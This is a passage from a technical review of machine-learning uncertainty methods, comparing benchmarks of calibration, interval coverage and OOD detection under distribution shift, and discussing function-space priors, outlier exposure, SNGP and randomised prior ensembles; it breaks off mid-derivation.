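Benchmarks test many methods on the same realistic datasets. Most report only averages, which can hide disagreements about individual inputs, but a few recent studies compare methods input by input.

### Two earlier benchmarks

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty methods. It tested classifiers trained on images, text and advertising data on increasingly altered inputs, such as rotated digits and corrupted photographs. Every method's uncertainty became less reliable as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't mean good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on ordinary test images but did worse than other methods on heavily corrupted ones. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and the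 order of the methods was fairly consistent across datasets except on MNIST.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared methods on several tasks with ImageNet, including OOD detection and predicting the classifier's mistakes. The best method depended on the task. They also found that aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the same model were often strongly correlated, although they are supposed to measure different kinds of uncertainty. Two scores can therefore agree because neither isolates the kind it is meant to measure.

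### Engineering data at three degrees of shift

Both benchmarks mainly concern classification. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with numerical outcomes. Each method had to produce intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time.

Each dataset was split in three ways. In the random split, the test cases resemble the training cases. In the soft shift, both sets cover the same range, but the test cases are concentrated at one end. For most datasets, a case goes into the training set with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is a variable such as temperature, measured in standard deviations from its average. This probability is 82% for a case one standard deviation below average and 18% for a case one standard deviation above.

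In the hard shift, five datasets require extrapolation:

- Concrete: train on samples up to 28 days old, test on older ones.
- Energy: train on buildings with glazing up to 25%, test at 40%.
- Power plant: train on the coolest 75% of hours, test on the hottest 25%.
- Yacht: train at lower speeds relative to hull length, test at higher ones.
- Naval: train on ship speeds up to 21 knots, test at 24 to 27 knots.

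The other two datasets involve a jet-engine fault absent from the training data and an air-quality sensor entering its first winter. Their test inputs mostly overlap with the training inputs, but the relation between input and outcome changes, so only the five extrapolation datasets clearly test OOD inputs.

Eleven methods always gave a finite interval, and their average coverage under hard shift was between 40% and 75%. The table shows results for eight of them, averaged over all seven datasets. Interval width is given as a share of the outcome's full range.

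| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal GP | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| GP | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| BNN with mean-field VI | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
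| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

The conformal GP rescales a GP's intervals using held-out cases, and split conformal puts an interval of constant width around a tree model's prediction. A quantile forest takes its intervals from the training outcomes that its trees group with the new input. NGBoost uses trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation.

In the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, as expected from their guarantee. Under hard shift, methods with wider intervals mostly had higher coverage. Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was another 5 to 10 points below the average for most methods. In three datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, and coverage was lowest in the band farthest from the training data.

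Lawal and colleagues judged coverage and width together using the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus, if the interval misses the true value, 40 times the distance between them. They ranked the 11 methods by this score on each dataset and detected no difference in rank under hard shift (p = 0.63). The average ranks ran from 4.4 to 7.9. Random ranks averaged over seven datasets would vary around 6 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so this spread is close to what chance would produce. With only seven datasets, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the researchers don't claim that the methods are equivalent.

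The methods disagreed with one another. On the extrapolation datasets, coverage averaged 46% and ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the method and dataset. As in the image comparisons by Tajwar and colleagues, no method was best on every dataset. On concrete, split conformal had the best Winkler score; on building energy, the deep ensemble; on the power plant data, a network trained to predict quantiles; and on the yacht data, the conformal GP, with a coverage of 32%.

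The ranking of methods reversed between kinds of shift. The GP methods had the highest coverage on average but the lowest on the air-quality data, at 71% and 72%, while the best method there reached 92%. A GP widens its intervals when inputs are far from the training data, but most of the winter inputs were not. In one run, the GP's coverage stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March. Held-out readings from before December did not reveal this problem, because coverage on them was at least 93%.

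### Three ways the intervals failed

Tree-based intervals failed on the building data, where heating load rises with the amount of glazing. Buildings with 40% glazing averaged 25.4 kWh/m², but two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last threshold. Their intervals stayed the same too. Coverage for all five tree-based methods was between 2% and 4% on the building data and 0% on the yacht data. Conformal calibration didn't help because it widens the intervals by an amount learned where the trees were accurate.

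The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, closer to the truth than the trees' prediction. The GP predicted 21.9, farther from the truth than the trees' prediction, because it was returning to the prior mean, but its interval also widened.

How much a GP's interval widens depends on the kernel. Lawal and colleagues tested the RBF kernel and two Matérn kernels, which describe rougher functions. They compared the RBF kernel with whichever of the three did best on held-out training cases.

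| Dataset and method | Coverage with RBF kernel | Coverage with chosen kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, GP | 8% | 48% |
| Energy, conformal GP | 25% | 72% |
| Naval, GP | 100% | 80% |
| Naval, conformal GP | 100% | 54% |

Changing the kernel raised coverage by as much as 47 points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 46 in others. With the RBF kernel, the GP reached full coverage on the naval data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's entire range, so they were useless in practice.

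This comparison comes closer to isolating one assumption than any other in the benchmark. The energy training set had only 370 cases, so the GP posterior was exact and the 40-point change can't be due to approximation error. (The naval GP used a sparse approximation.) However, the software also refitted each kernel's length-scales, prior variance and noise level to the data, so the kernel's shape wasn't the only thing that changed.

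The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, with coverage of only 60%, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger. On the median dataset, the Spearman rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65. Multiplying every width by a constant above 1 would raise coverage without changing the ranking, but the right constant depends on how large the errors are in the new region. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a constant fitted to familiar data would work. Split conformal's intervals all have the same width, so rescaling them could not produce a useful ranking.

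Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, loss of coverage correlated with growth in prediction error (Spearman correlation 0.74). Errors grew 1.4-fold on the power-plant data but 70-fold on the yacht data. This suggests that much of the difference in coverage between datasets comes from how badly the predictions extrapolate, which depends on the true relation between inputs and outputs as well as on the method. The three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift still covered only 40% to 55% of cases, because their intervals didn't widen enough.

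### Tuning on familiar data

People usually choose a method's settings by testing them on held-out training data. Lawal and colleagues did this for eight methods on each of the seven datasets, with five random seeds, which gave 280 pairs of tuned and default models. They then checked whether improvement on the held-out data predicted improvement on the test data.

| Test data | Correlation between the two gains | Share of cases in which tuning helped |
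|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, the gain on familiar data was almost uncorrelated with the gain on unfamiliar data. The settings still mattered a great deal there, but their gains and losses roughly cancelled. The chosen kernel made the conformal GP's Winkler score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data.

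This resembles the dead-pixel problem in MNIST, since data from buildings with little glazing are of little use in choosing how a model should extrapolate to more glazing. Evidence for how general this is is limited, because the study tried at most 12 candidate settings per method and defined only one hard shift per dataset. It is also a preprint, and its code is due to be released on publication.

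### Refusing to give an interval

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, could abstain. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the test data, and estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs. The new case also has a weight, and a finite 95% interval requires the calibration cases to hold at least 95% of the total. Otherwise the method returns an infinite interval, which Lawal and colleagues count as an abstention. With equal weights, a finite interval requires at least 19 calibration cases, since 19/20 is 95%.

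On the extrapolation datasets, the method abstained on 98% of test cases. Abstaining is appropriate when no calibration case resembles the new one, but the few predictions it did make weren't always reliable. On the concrete dataset, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, about eight per run, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

Abstention didn't always indicate OOD inputs. The method also abstained on 31% of yacht cases in the random split, where the effective number of calibration cases was only 19. Under soft shift, that number fell to 7 and abstentions rose to 76%. Better weight estimates wouldn't solve this. On six datasets where the exact weights could be calculated under soft shift, using them raised abstentions slightly, from 26% to 28% of cases.

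Even when the inputs haven't shifted, calibration cases can also fail to be interchangeable with new ones. The jet-engine data contain many measurements from each engine. When the researchers put measurements from the same engines into both training and calibration, split conformal's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. The model had already seen the calibration engines, so its errors on them were unusually small.

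### Agreement input by input

Coverage and average rank can't show whether methods are uncertain about the same inputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) measured this directly for a BNN with mean-field VI, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They trained all three to similar accuracy and used the same uncertainty score for each, the standard deviation of a class probability across repeated predictions or ensemble members.

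Two of the tasks used genetic sequences 150 letters long. In one, the networks had to identify which of six proteins binds to an artificial DNA sequence. In the other, they did the same for real RNA sequences and three proteins. A third task was to tell apart four types of bone-marrow cell from measurements of gene activity.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two methods rank the same inputs by uncertainty. The methods agree on a pair of inputs if they rank the same one as more uncertain. Without ties, tau is the share of all pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

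On the DNA task and the RNA task with one correct protein per sequence, the median tau was between 0.51 and 0.78 for the three pairs of methods, which means two methods ordered about 76% to 89% of input pairs the same way. Agreement was lower when a sequence could bind several proteins. All these figures are from test sequences like those in the training data.

Some of the remaining disagreement is random noise. Saran and colleagues recalculated the ranking from five of the ten ensemble members, and its tau with the full ensemble's ranking was 0.90. For the BNN, rankings from 50 and 100 predictions had a tau of 0.93. These values probably overstate how well two independent runs would agree, because the smaller set is part of the larger one. Even so, sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.51 and 1.

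The single-cell task showed a different pattern. With balanced classes, dropout had a median tau of 0.12 with the BNN and −0.12 with the ensemble, while the BNN and the ensemble still agreed to some extent. Dropout's standard deviation was large for nearly every cell, typically between 0.14 and 0.22, although the network classified about 99% of cells correctly. Dropout switched off an average of three of the ten units in each layer, which may be enough to disturb even an easy prediction.

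Dropout's scores were still useful for finding mistakes, despite its low tau. About 1% of cells were misclassified. Among the most uncertain tenth of cells, the error rate was 11% for the BNN, 6% for dropout and 0.6% for the ensemble. The ensemble's ranking was closer than dropout's to the BNN's, yet dropout was much better at finding mistakes. Tau counts every pair of inputs equally, and here nearly all pairs were of two correctly classified cells, whose order may not matter.

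One type of cell made up 93% of the tenth of cells that the ensemble was most uncertain about. The ensemble's members assigned different probabilities to cells that they all classified correctly. Its average confidence was 75%, while its accuracy was 99%.

### Dropout settings and unequal classes

Saran and colleagues also changed the dropout settings at prediction time without retraining the networks. These are the results on the artificial DNA sequences:

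| Units switched off | Accuracy | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, last dropout layer only | 95.0% | 0.000018 |
| 50%, last dropout layer only | 95.0% | 0.00018 |
| 25%, all dropout layers | 94.9% | 0.0035 |
| 50%, all dropout layers | 94.4% | 0.16 |

Uncertainties from the same trained networks differed almost 9,000-fold across settings, while accuracy hardly changed. In the setting with the lowest uncertainty, the standard deviation was exactly zero for 9.6% of the sequences, so the score couldn't rank them. "Monte Carlo dropout" therefore covers more than one set of assumptions, and users can learn little about the other settings from a benchmark that tests only one.

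Methods that rank inputs similarly can respond in opposite ways to a change in the training data. One RNA experiment compared networks trained on equal numbers of sequences for each of three proteins with networks trained on many more sequences for two of them. The third protein, QKI, had about 820 training sequences in both cases, so it was relatively rare in the second. From the first case to the second, the median standard deviation for sequences assigned to QKI rose about 23-fold for the BNN and about 290-fold for dropout, but fell by about 70% for the ensemble.

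The methods' rankings agreed moderately well in both versions of the data. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it couldn't have detected the opposite movements.

### Human and coronavirus sequences

To test the networks trained on human RNA on OOD inputs, Saran and colleagues applied them to eight coronavirus genomes, cut into pieces as long as the training sequences. Nobody had measured which proteins bind to these pieces, so the researchers could check whether the scores could be used to identify the pieces as unfamiliar, but not whether the predictions were right.

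| Method | Median score, human | Median score, viral | AUROC | Share of viral pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 87% | 35% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.002 | 0.15 | 84% | 26% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 89% | 41% |

Each method flagged sequences that scored above the 95th percentile of its scores on human sequences, so it also flagged about 5% of the human sequences. All three methods ranked most viral pieces above most human sequences, but at this threshold they missed between 59% and 74% of the viral pieces.

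Saran and colleagues emphasize that the BNN responded most strongly to the viruses. Its median uncertainty did rise the most in absolute terms, but dropout's rose the most in relative terms, by about 12,000-fold, compared with 425-fold for the BNN and 75-fold for the ensemble. In their experiments with unequal classes, they used a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios. On that scale, dropout would have shown the strongest response to the viruses. Dropout was also slightly better at detection on average, but its range across five runs overlapped with the BNN's.

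These results also don't show whether the methods flagged the same pieces. Dropout flagged 41% and the BNN 35%, so dropout could have flagged all of the pieces the BNN did, or none of them. Measuring the overlap would require comparing the methods input by input on the viral pieces, as the researchers did on the human sequences.

### Agreement among language-model estimators

For language models, agreement can mean either that two uncertainty estimators rank the same answers in the same order or that the estimators that work best on one task also work best on another.

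Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 estimators on three small open models and four datasets. A hallucination here is an answer unsupported by the supplied documents or by knowledge the model should have, though the exact criterion varied by dataset.

None of the four datasets labels its inputs as OOD. One includes documents with each question, and two draw their questions from Wikipedia, which serves as a proxy for what the models saw in training. The fourth contains questions about invented things, such as an animal species that doesn't exist, and the right response is to reject the premise. These questions are the closest to OOD inputs, but their wording can be ordinary, since only the named thing has to be new.

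Among the seven estimators that detected hallucinations best on average, three ranked answers very similarly, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.78 between each pair. One uses the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, another checks whether likely alternative words would have changed the meaning, and the third combines the answer's probability with differences in meaning between several sampled answers. All three use the model's word probabilities, which probably explains much of their agreement. An estimator that uses only contradictions between sampled answers correlated weakly with the others.

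The ranking of the estimators changed much more. With the model fixed, rankings by AUROC on different datasets had an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13. With the dataset fixed, rankings for different models agreed more, with a tau of 0.71 for long Wikipedia answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 for questions with supplied documents and 0.30 for the invented things. A user therefore can't assume that the best estimator on one task will be good on another.

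On one combination of model and dataset, answer length predicted hallucinations better than any of the 46 estimators, with an AUROC of 75%. Longer answers contained more hallucinations. Two estimators that partly track length could therefore agree with each other, and even do well on this task, without capturing much about the model's knowledge.

Estimators based on distance from a set of reference answers were usually among the worst. Mahalanobis distance, one such estimator, ranked in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer needn't be unusual for the model that produced it.

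### Several scores from the same five grades

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade students' answers. They requested five grades for each answer and compared 14 measures of how much the outputs varied. They don't present the students' answers as OOD, so this is evidence about these measures on ordinary inputs.

Four of the measures use only the grades. Suppose that a model gives one answer the grades 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another answer 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Higher values mean more uncertainty:

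| Measure | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different grades | 2 | 3 |
| Share outside the most common grade | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| 1 minus the gap between the two most common grades | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Two measures give the second answer higher uncertainty, one gives the first higher uncertainty, and one gives a tie. The model, prompt and training data are the same in every row, so the disagreement comes only from the choice of measure. None of the four accounts for how far apart the grades are. Replacing both 2s in the first list with 0s would not change any of the four values, although a grader might find the new list far more worrying.

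Li and colleagues found that entropy had the best average rank for detecting wrong grades across 14 questions and 14 language models. A version of entropy that first groups the models' written explanations by meaning had the worst average rank. That approach comes from research on open-ended answers, where the same statement can be worded in many ways. The ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models or prompting styles.

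### What observation can't settle

These studies seldom show why methods disagree. In the genomics study, for example, the BNN and the ensemble differed in more than their approximation. The BNN had a prior and an extra term in its loss, and it trained on the whole dataset at every step, for up to 1,000 passes. The ensemble's networks used small batches and trained for at most 50 passes on the RNA data. Any of these differences could help explain why the two methods responded in opposite ways to unequal classes. Saran and colleagues tested only one configuration of the BNN and didn't vary its prior.

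The methods were matched for accuracy, which rules out one alternative explanation but not the others. Adding more datasets wouldn't rule those out either, as long as each method makes the same combination of assumptions on every dataset. More datasets could show that BNNs usually respond to rare classes in a certain way, but not whether their prior is the reason.

Agreement between methods isn't evidence that they are correct, either. In another genomics experiment, Saran and colleagues swapped half the training labels between two proteins. With enough data, an ideal posterior would learn that each label is about equally likely for those sequences, so it would report high aleatoric uncertainty and its draws would differ little. Instead, the standard deviation for the affected proteins rose by a factor of roughly 30 to 90 in all three methods. The researchers think the networks fitted the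 wrong labels. The scores helped locate the corrupted classes, but all three methods reported label randomness as uncertainty about the model.

Methods that share an assumption also tend to agree when it is wrong. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, all five tree-based methods gave intervals that missed at least 96% of the true values for the buildings with 40% glazing. Treating the benchmark's 11 methods as independent would count the same extrapolation error five times.

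## Experiments that build in a chosen assumption

Some researchers have tried to decide in advance how a method should behave on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments come closest to the direct test of Steiner's conjecture, in which only one assumption changes.

### Training a network to follow a Gaussian process

*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the prior on a network's outputs instead of its weights. The user can then state an assumption, such as that the function is periodic, by choosing a kernel. Such an assumption is hard to express as a prior on weights because the weights determine the network's function in a complicated way.

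Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a measurement set, which contains some training inputs and some random inputs from the region where the user needs predictions.
2. Draw settings of the weights at random and compute the network's outputs at those inputs.
3. Estimate the KL divergence between the distribution of these outputs and the prior's distribution at the same inputs.
4. Adjust the distribution over the weights to fit the training labels better and to reduce the divergence.

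Sun and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 ReLU units on 20 noisy points from the curve y = 2 sin(4x), with x between −2 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 2. Each measurement set contained all 20 training inputs and 40 random ones between −5 and 5. They trained the network once with an RBF kernel as its prior and once with the sum of a periodic and an RBF kernel. Each time, its predictions closely resembled those of an exact GP with the same kernel, though its uncertainty was slightly too low. The architecture and data were the same in both runs, so the kernel explains the difference in extrapolation. Mean-field VI with an ordinary prior on the weights failed to fit the points. When the researchers scaled down the prior term by a factor of 1,000, it fitted them but didn't extrapolate sensibly.

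This control didn't usually reduce accuracy on familiar data. The new method had a lower error than mean-field VI on four of five small regression datasets with random splits. On the building energy dataset, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.57 for mean-field VI. On the fifth dataset, about wine quality, its error was higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. In these tests, the researchers chose only the form of the kernel and fitted its scale to the training data.

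### Why the prior applies only at chosen inputs

Sun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum of the divergences over all finite measurement sets. For a neural network and a GP, it is usually infinite. For example, the network f(x) = wx has one random weight, w. At x = 1 alone, its output can have a finite divergence from a GP with an RBF kernel. At x = 1 and x = 2 together, the network always satisfies f(2) = 2f(1). The GP gives this relation probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. A larger network can match the GP at more inputs, but it still has a finite number of weights.

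*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) proves that this kind of training has no sensible objective if the prior is a non-degenerate GP and the approximation contains only well-behaved models with a fixed set of parameters. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the size of the measurement sets. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) instead proposes a modified divergence.

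With limited measurement sets, the prior constrains the network only where the user applies it. If a set X includes every training input, the quantity that training maximises is

log p(D) − KL(q_X ‖ p_X(· | D)),

where q_X is the distribution of the network's outputs at X and p_X(· | D) is the exact posterior there. Raising this quantity brings the network closer to the posterior at X. Elsewhere, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalizes. In the sine test, no measurement points lay beyond −5 and 5. A ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line, so this one couldn't have repeated forever, whatever its prior.

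Sun and colleagues also tried searching automatically for the inputs where the divergence was largest, but the network then generalized poorly. They explain that the search tends to choose inputs close to the training data, so training doesn't make the network follow the prior farther away. The user therefore has to specify both where unfamiliar inputs are likely to appear and what the function should look like there.

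### Changing only the context images

In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to image classifiers. They call the extra inputs context points and use a prior that is highly uncertain at those points. The prior and the approximation share the same architecture, so the divergence between their distributions over functions is no larger than the divergence between their distributions over weights. To compute the divergence over functions, they treat the network as a linear function of its weights around the weights' mean. The outputs at the context points are then Gaussian, and the divergence between two Gaussians has a formula.

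The experiments used two kinds of context for each classifier: images of a single colour, and images from a dataset related to the training data. The related images were handwritten Japanese characters for the clothing classifier and CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network and a deep ensemble.

| Method | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: AUROC, digits | Clothing: AUROC, letters | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: AUROC, house numbers |
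|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Single-colour context | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Related context | 93.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 89.2% | 83.2% | 95.1% | 98.0% |

Replacing the single-colour images with related ones improved detection in every test without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that the assumption caused the change. However, the researchers' procedure also allows tuning the number and size of the context sets, so these may have differed between versions.

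The choice of context uses knowledge about the unfamiliar inputs. None of the test digits or letters appeared in the context, but the Japanese characters used as context look much more like them than clothes do. On CIFAR-10, using single-colour images as context barely improved on the ordinary network. The deep ensemble needed no context, yet it detected house numbers as well as the version with CIFAR-100 context did and was more accurate.

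Rudner and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect a diabetic eye disease in scans from the United States, then tested them on scans from India made with different equipment. Their method did well, but Monte Carlo dropout did better.

### Setting the prior before training

*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) keeps the prior on the weights but first tunes it to resemble a GP. It draws functions from both priors and adjusts the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This tuning needs no labels. The paper then samples the posterior with a stochastic Markov chain method.

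For example, in the earlier network with four hidden layers of 50 units, lowering the variance of the weights after the first layer from 1 to 0.04, while leaving the biases alone, reduces the output's standard deviation at the origin from about 640 to about 2.2. For two Gaussians with mean zero, a common version of the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so the distance from a GP with standard deviation 1 falls from about 639 to about 1.2. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when the network can't match the GP exactly.

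The paper reports better performance than with other priors on a wide range of regression and classification problems. But its objective again compares function values, so a good match in one region doesn't guarantee a good match elsewhere. In a wide ReLU network, for example, lowering the variance of the weights can't stop the prior variance from growing with distance from the origin.

Changing the activation function can build an assumption into the whole input space. Suppose a hidden unit computes √2 cos(wx + b), where w has a normal distribution with variance 1/ℓ² and b is uniform between 0 and 2π. The average product of its outputs at x and x' is

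E[cos(w(x − x'))] + E[cos(w(x + x') + 2b)] = exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²)).

The random phase b makes the second average zero, which leaves the RBF kernel. This prior is stationary: its covariance depends only on the difference between the inputs, so the prior doesn't change far from the origin. Meronen and colleagues used a similar principle to design activation functions for the Matérn kernels. The user no longer needs a measurement set but still has to choose ℓ and a measure of distance. D'Angelo and Henning tested cosine networks on two-dimensional inputs, and the networks behaved as this derivation predicts, but their RBF kernels had no consistent advantage over ReLU kernels on images.

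### Outliers in the training set

Using context images resembles outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018 for ordinary classifiers. In outlier exposure, the developer trains the network to give every class equal probability on a set of real outliers and to predict the correct labels on familiar images. Prior networks apply a similar idea to second-order distributions.

One can derive the best possible output under this loss. At an input x, let p be the density of familiar images, q the density of outliers, η_k the true probability of class k among familiar images, and λ the weight of the outliers in the loss. With K classes, the loss is smallest when the network gives class k the probability

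(p η_k + λ q/K) / (p + λ q).

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 1 and a familiar image like x would certainly have the label 8. The probability of 8 should then be 10.9% if images like x are 100 times as common among the outliers as among the familiar images, 55% if they are equally common in both, and 99.1% if they are 100 times as common among the familiar images.

The confidence therefore depends on the ratio of the two densities, which doesn't change with the coordinates. But where both densities are zero, the loss has no effect. The formula may also explain why outlier training can reduce accuracy on altered images of the original classes, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If an altered image resembles the outliers more than the familiar images, training pushes its class probabilities towards equality.

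Noise contrastive priors (Hafner et al., 2018) train a Bayesian neural network to be uncertain at points made by adding random noise to training inputs, so they don't need real outliers. In low dimensions, many of these points aren't outliers. If training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 92% of the noisy inputs still fall in that range. The noise term then rewards high uncertainty in the same region where the data term rewards low uncertainty.

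Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, show an example in which a noise contrastive prior improves the uncertainty but distorts the main prediction. They attribute this to the fact that methods of this kind compute uncertainty from the spread of the predicted means, so a change in one affects the other. Their own method keeps the two separate:

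1. Train one part of the network to predict the mean outcome.
2. Estimate the density of the training inputs.
3. Draw points from that density and move each one in small steps towards lower density. These are the pseudo-inputs.
4. Train another part to predict the variance, fitting it to the data at training inputs and pulling it towards a chosen prior at pseudo-inputs.

The method's last step doesn't change the mean prediction, so it preserves accuracy by design. In an artificial regression problem, the variance levelled off at an arbitrary value without pseudo-inputs. Adding pseudo-inputs close to the training data was enough to make the variance approach the chosen level farther from the data.

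The user has to choose that level in advance. In this test, Segonne and colleagues set it to the highest noise level in the data, which can be far too low when the mean extrapolates badly. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, errors grew far more on some datasets than on others, and a user would not have known which level to choose from the training data alone.

### Features that preserve distance

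Even a well-chosen kernel can't detect an unfamiliar input if the network has already discarded what makes it unusual, a problem called feature collapse. For example, the network might give the letter B features close to those of the digit 8.

SNGP, which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this with spectral normalisation and an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. Spectral normalisation scales a weight matrix down if its largest singular value exceeds a limit. This value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a distance.

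The limit can also prevent distances from shrinking to zero if the network has residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. By the triangle inequality, the outputs for two inputs x and x' are at least

(1 − c) ‖x − x'‖

apart, so two different inputs can't get the same features. The guarantee becomes weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, one block preserves at least half of the original distance, but ten blocks guarantee only about 0.1% of it. With c = 0.9, ten blocks guarantee only one part in ten billion. The argument also doesn't cover layers that reduce the number of dimensions. And the distance it preserves is between raw inputs, which for images means comparing them pixel by pixel.

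In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) tested SNGP on a problem with one input between 0 and 1. The probability of class 1 rose smoothly with the input, but the training data contained nothing between 0.3 and 0.7. SNGP was more uncertain in this gap, as its assumption predicts. DUE makes almost the same assumption, since it also combines distance-preserving features with a GP, but it became more uncertain near the edges, where training data were plentiful. Still, SNGP was less accurate (84.4%) than DUE (88.0%) and the best methods (90.0%).

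This test can't isolate the effect of missing data. The true probability was 50% in the middle of the gap, so even a model that knew the entire curve would have been most uncertain about the outcome there.

Rudner and colleagues also included DUQ, another distance-based method designed to prevent feature collapse. For the clothing classifier, it raised the AUROC on letters from the ordinary network's 74.9% to 94.6%. For CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 94.7% to 92.7%. Its classification accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary network's in both cases, even though detection got worse for CIFAR-10.

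### Does making classes more compact hurt detection?

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested centre loss, which builds in an assumption that pushes features the other way. It adds a penalty to the usual loss equal to the squared distance between each training image's features and the centre of its class. This makes each class form a tighter cluster, which Ray had expected to help unfamiliar images stand out.

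The classifier was an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Its OOD score combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class centres and entropy. Removing centre loss raised the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 93.7% to 94.8% and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray concludes that centre loss significantly harms OOD detection.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the comparison used one random seed. Over five seeds, the average AUROC of the version with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points and ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The observed difference was 1.17 points, so chance could easily explain it.

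A tighter cluster could make unfamiliar images easier or harder to detect. Suppose that familiar features lie around a class centre with a standard deviation of 1 and an unfamiliar image lies 3 units away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 1/3 and the unfamiliar image stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 81. If training also pulls that image to within half a unit of the centre, the squared distance falls to 2.25. Centre loss applies only to training images, so it doesn't determine which happens.

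Ray also varied the outliers used to train the small network that combines the three measures into a score. One version used house numbers and noise, and the other used only noise. According to Ray's text, leaving out house numbers reduced the AUROC for detecting them from 91.6% to 89.1%, but the results table gives 92.2%, and 89.1% is the figure for CIFAR-100. So the table shows no benefit from training on real house numbers, even for detecting other house numbers. One reason may be that the small network received only three measures per image, so it could learn little about what house numbers look like. In Rudner and colleagues' method, by contrast, the context images could change the whole classifier.

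### Ensembles with deliberate disagreement

In 2018, Osband and colleagues introduced randomised prior functions, which make an ensemble's members disagree by design instead of relying on their different starting weights. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and one with fixed random weights. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, training does not directly push the trainable network to cancel the fixed one, so the members can continue to disagree. The fixed networks together act as a prior over functions, and the user chooses their architecture and scale.

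In a linear model, this procedure can reproduce the exact posterior. Take the earlier GP with a linear kernel and one observation y at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. For each member, draw a slope w₀ from a standard normal distribution and add fresh noise e, also with variance 0.01, to the observation. Then fit a correction to the slope, with a penalty for large corrections that matches the prior. The resulting slope is

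w₀ + (y + e − w₀) / 1.01,

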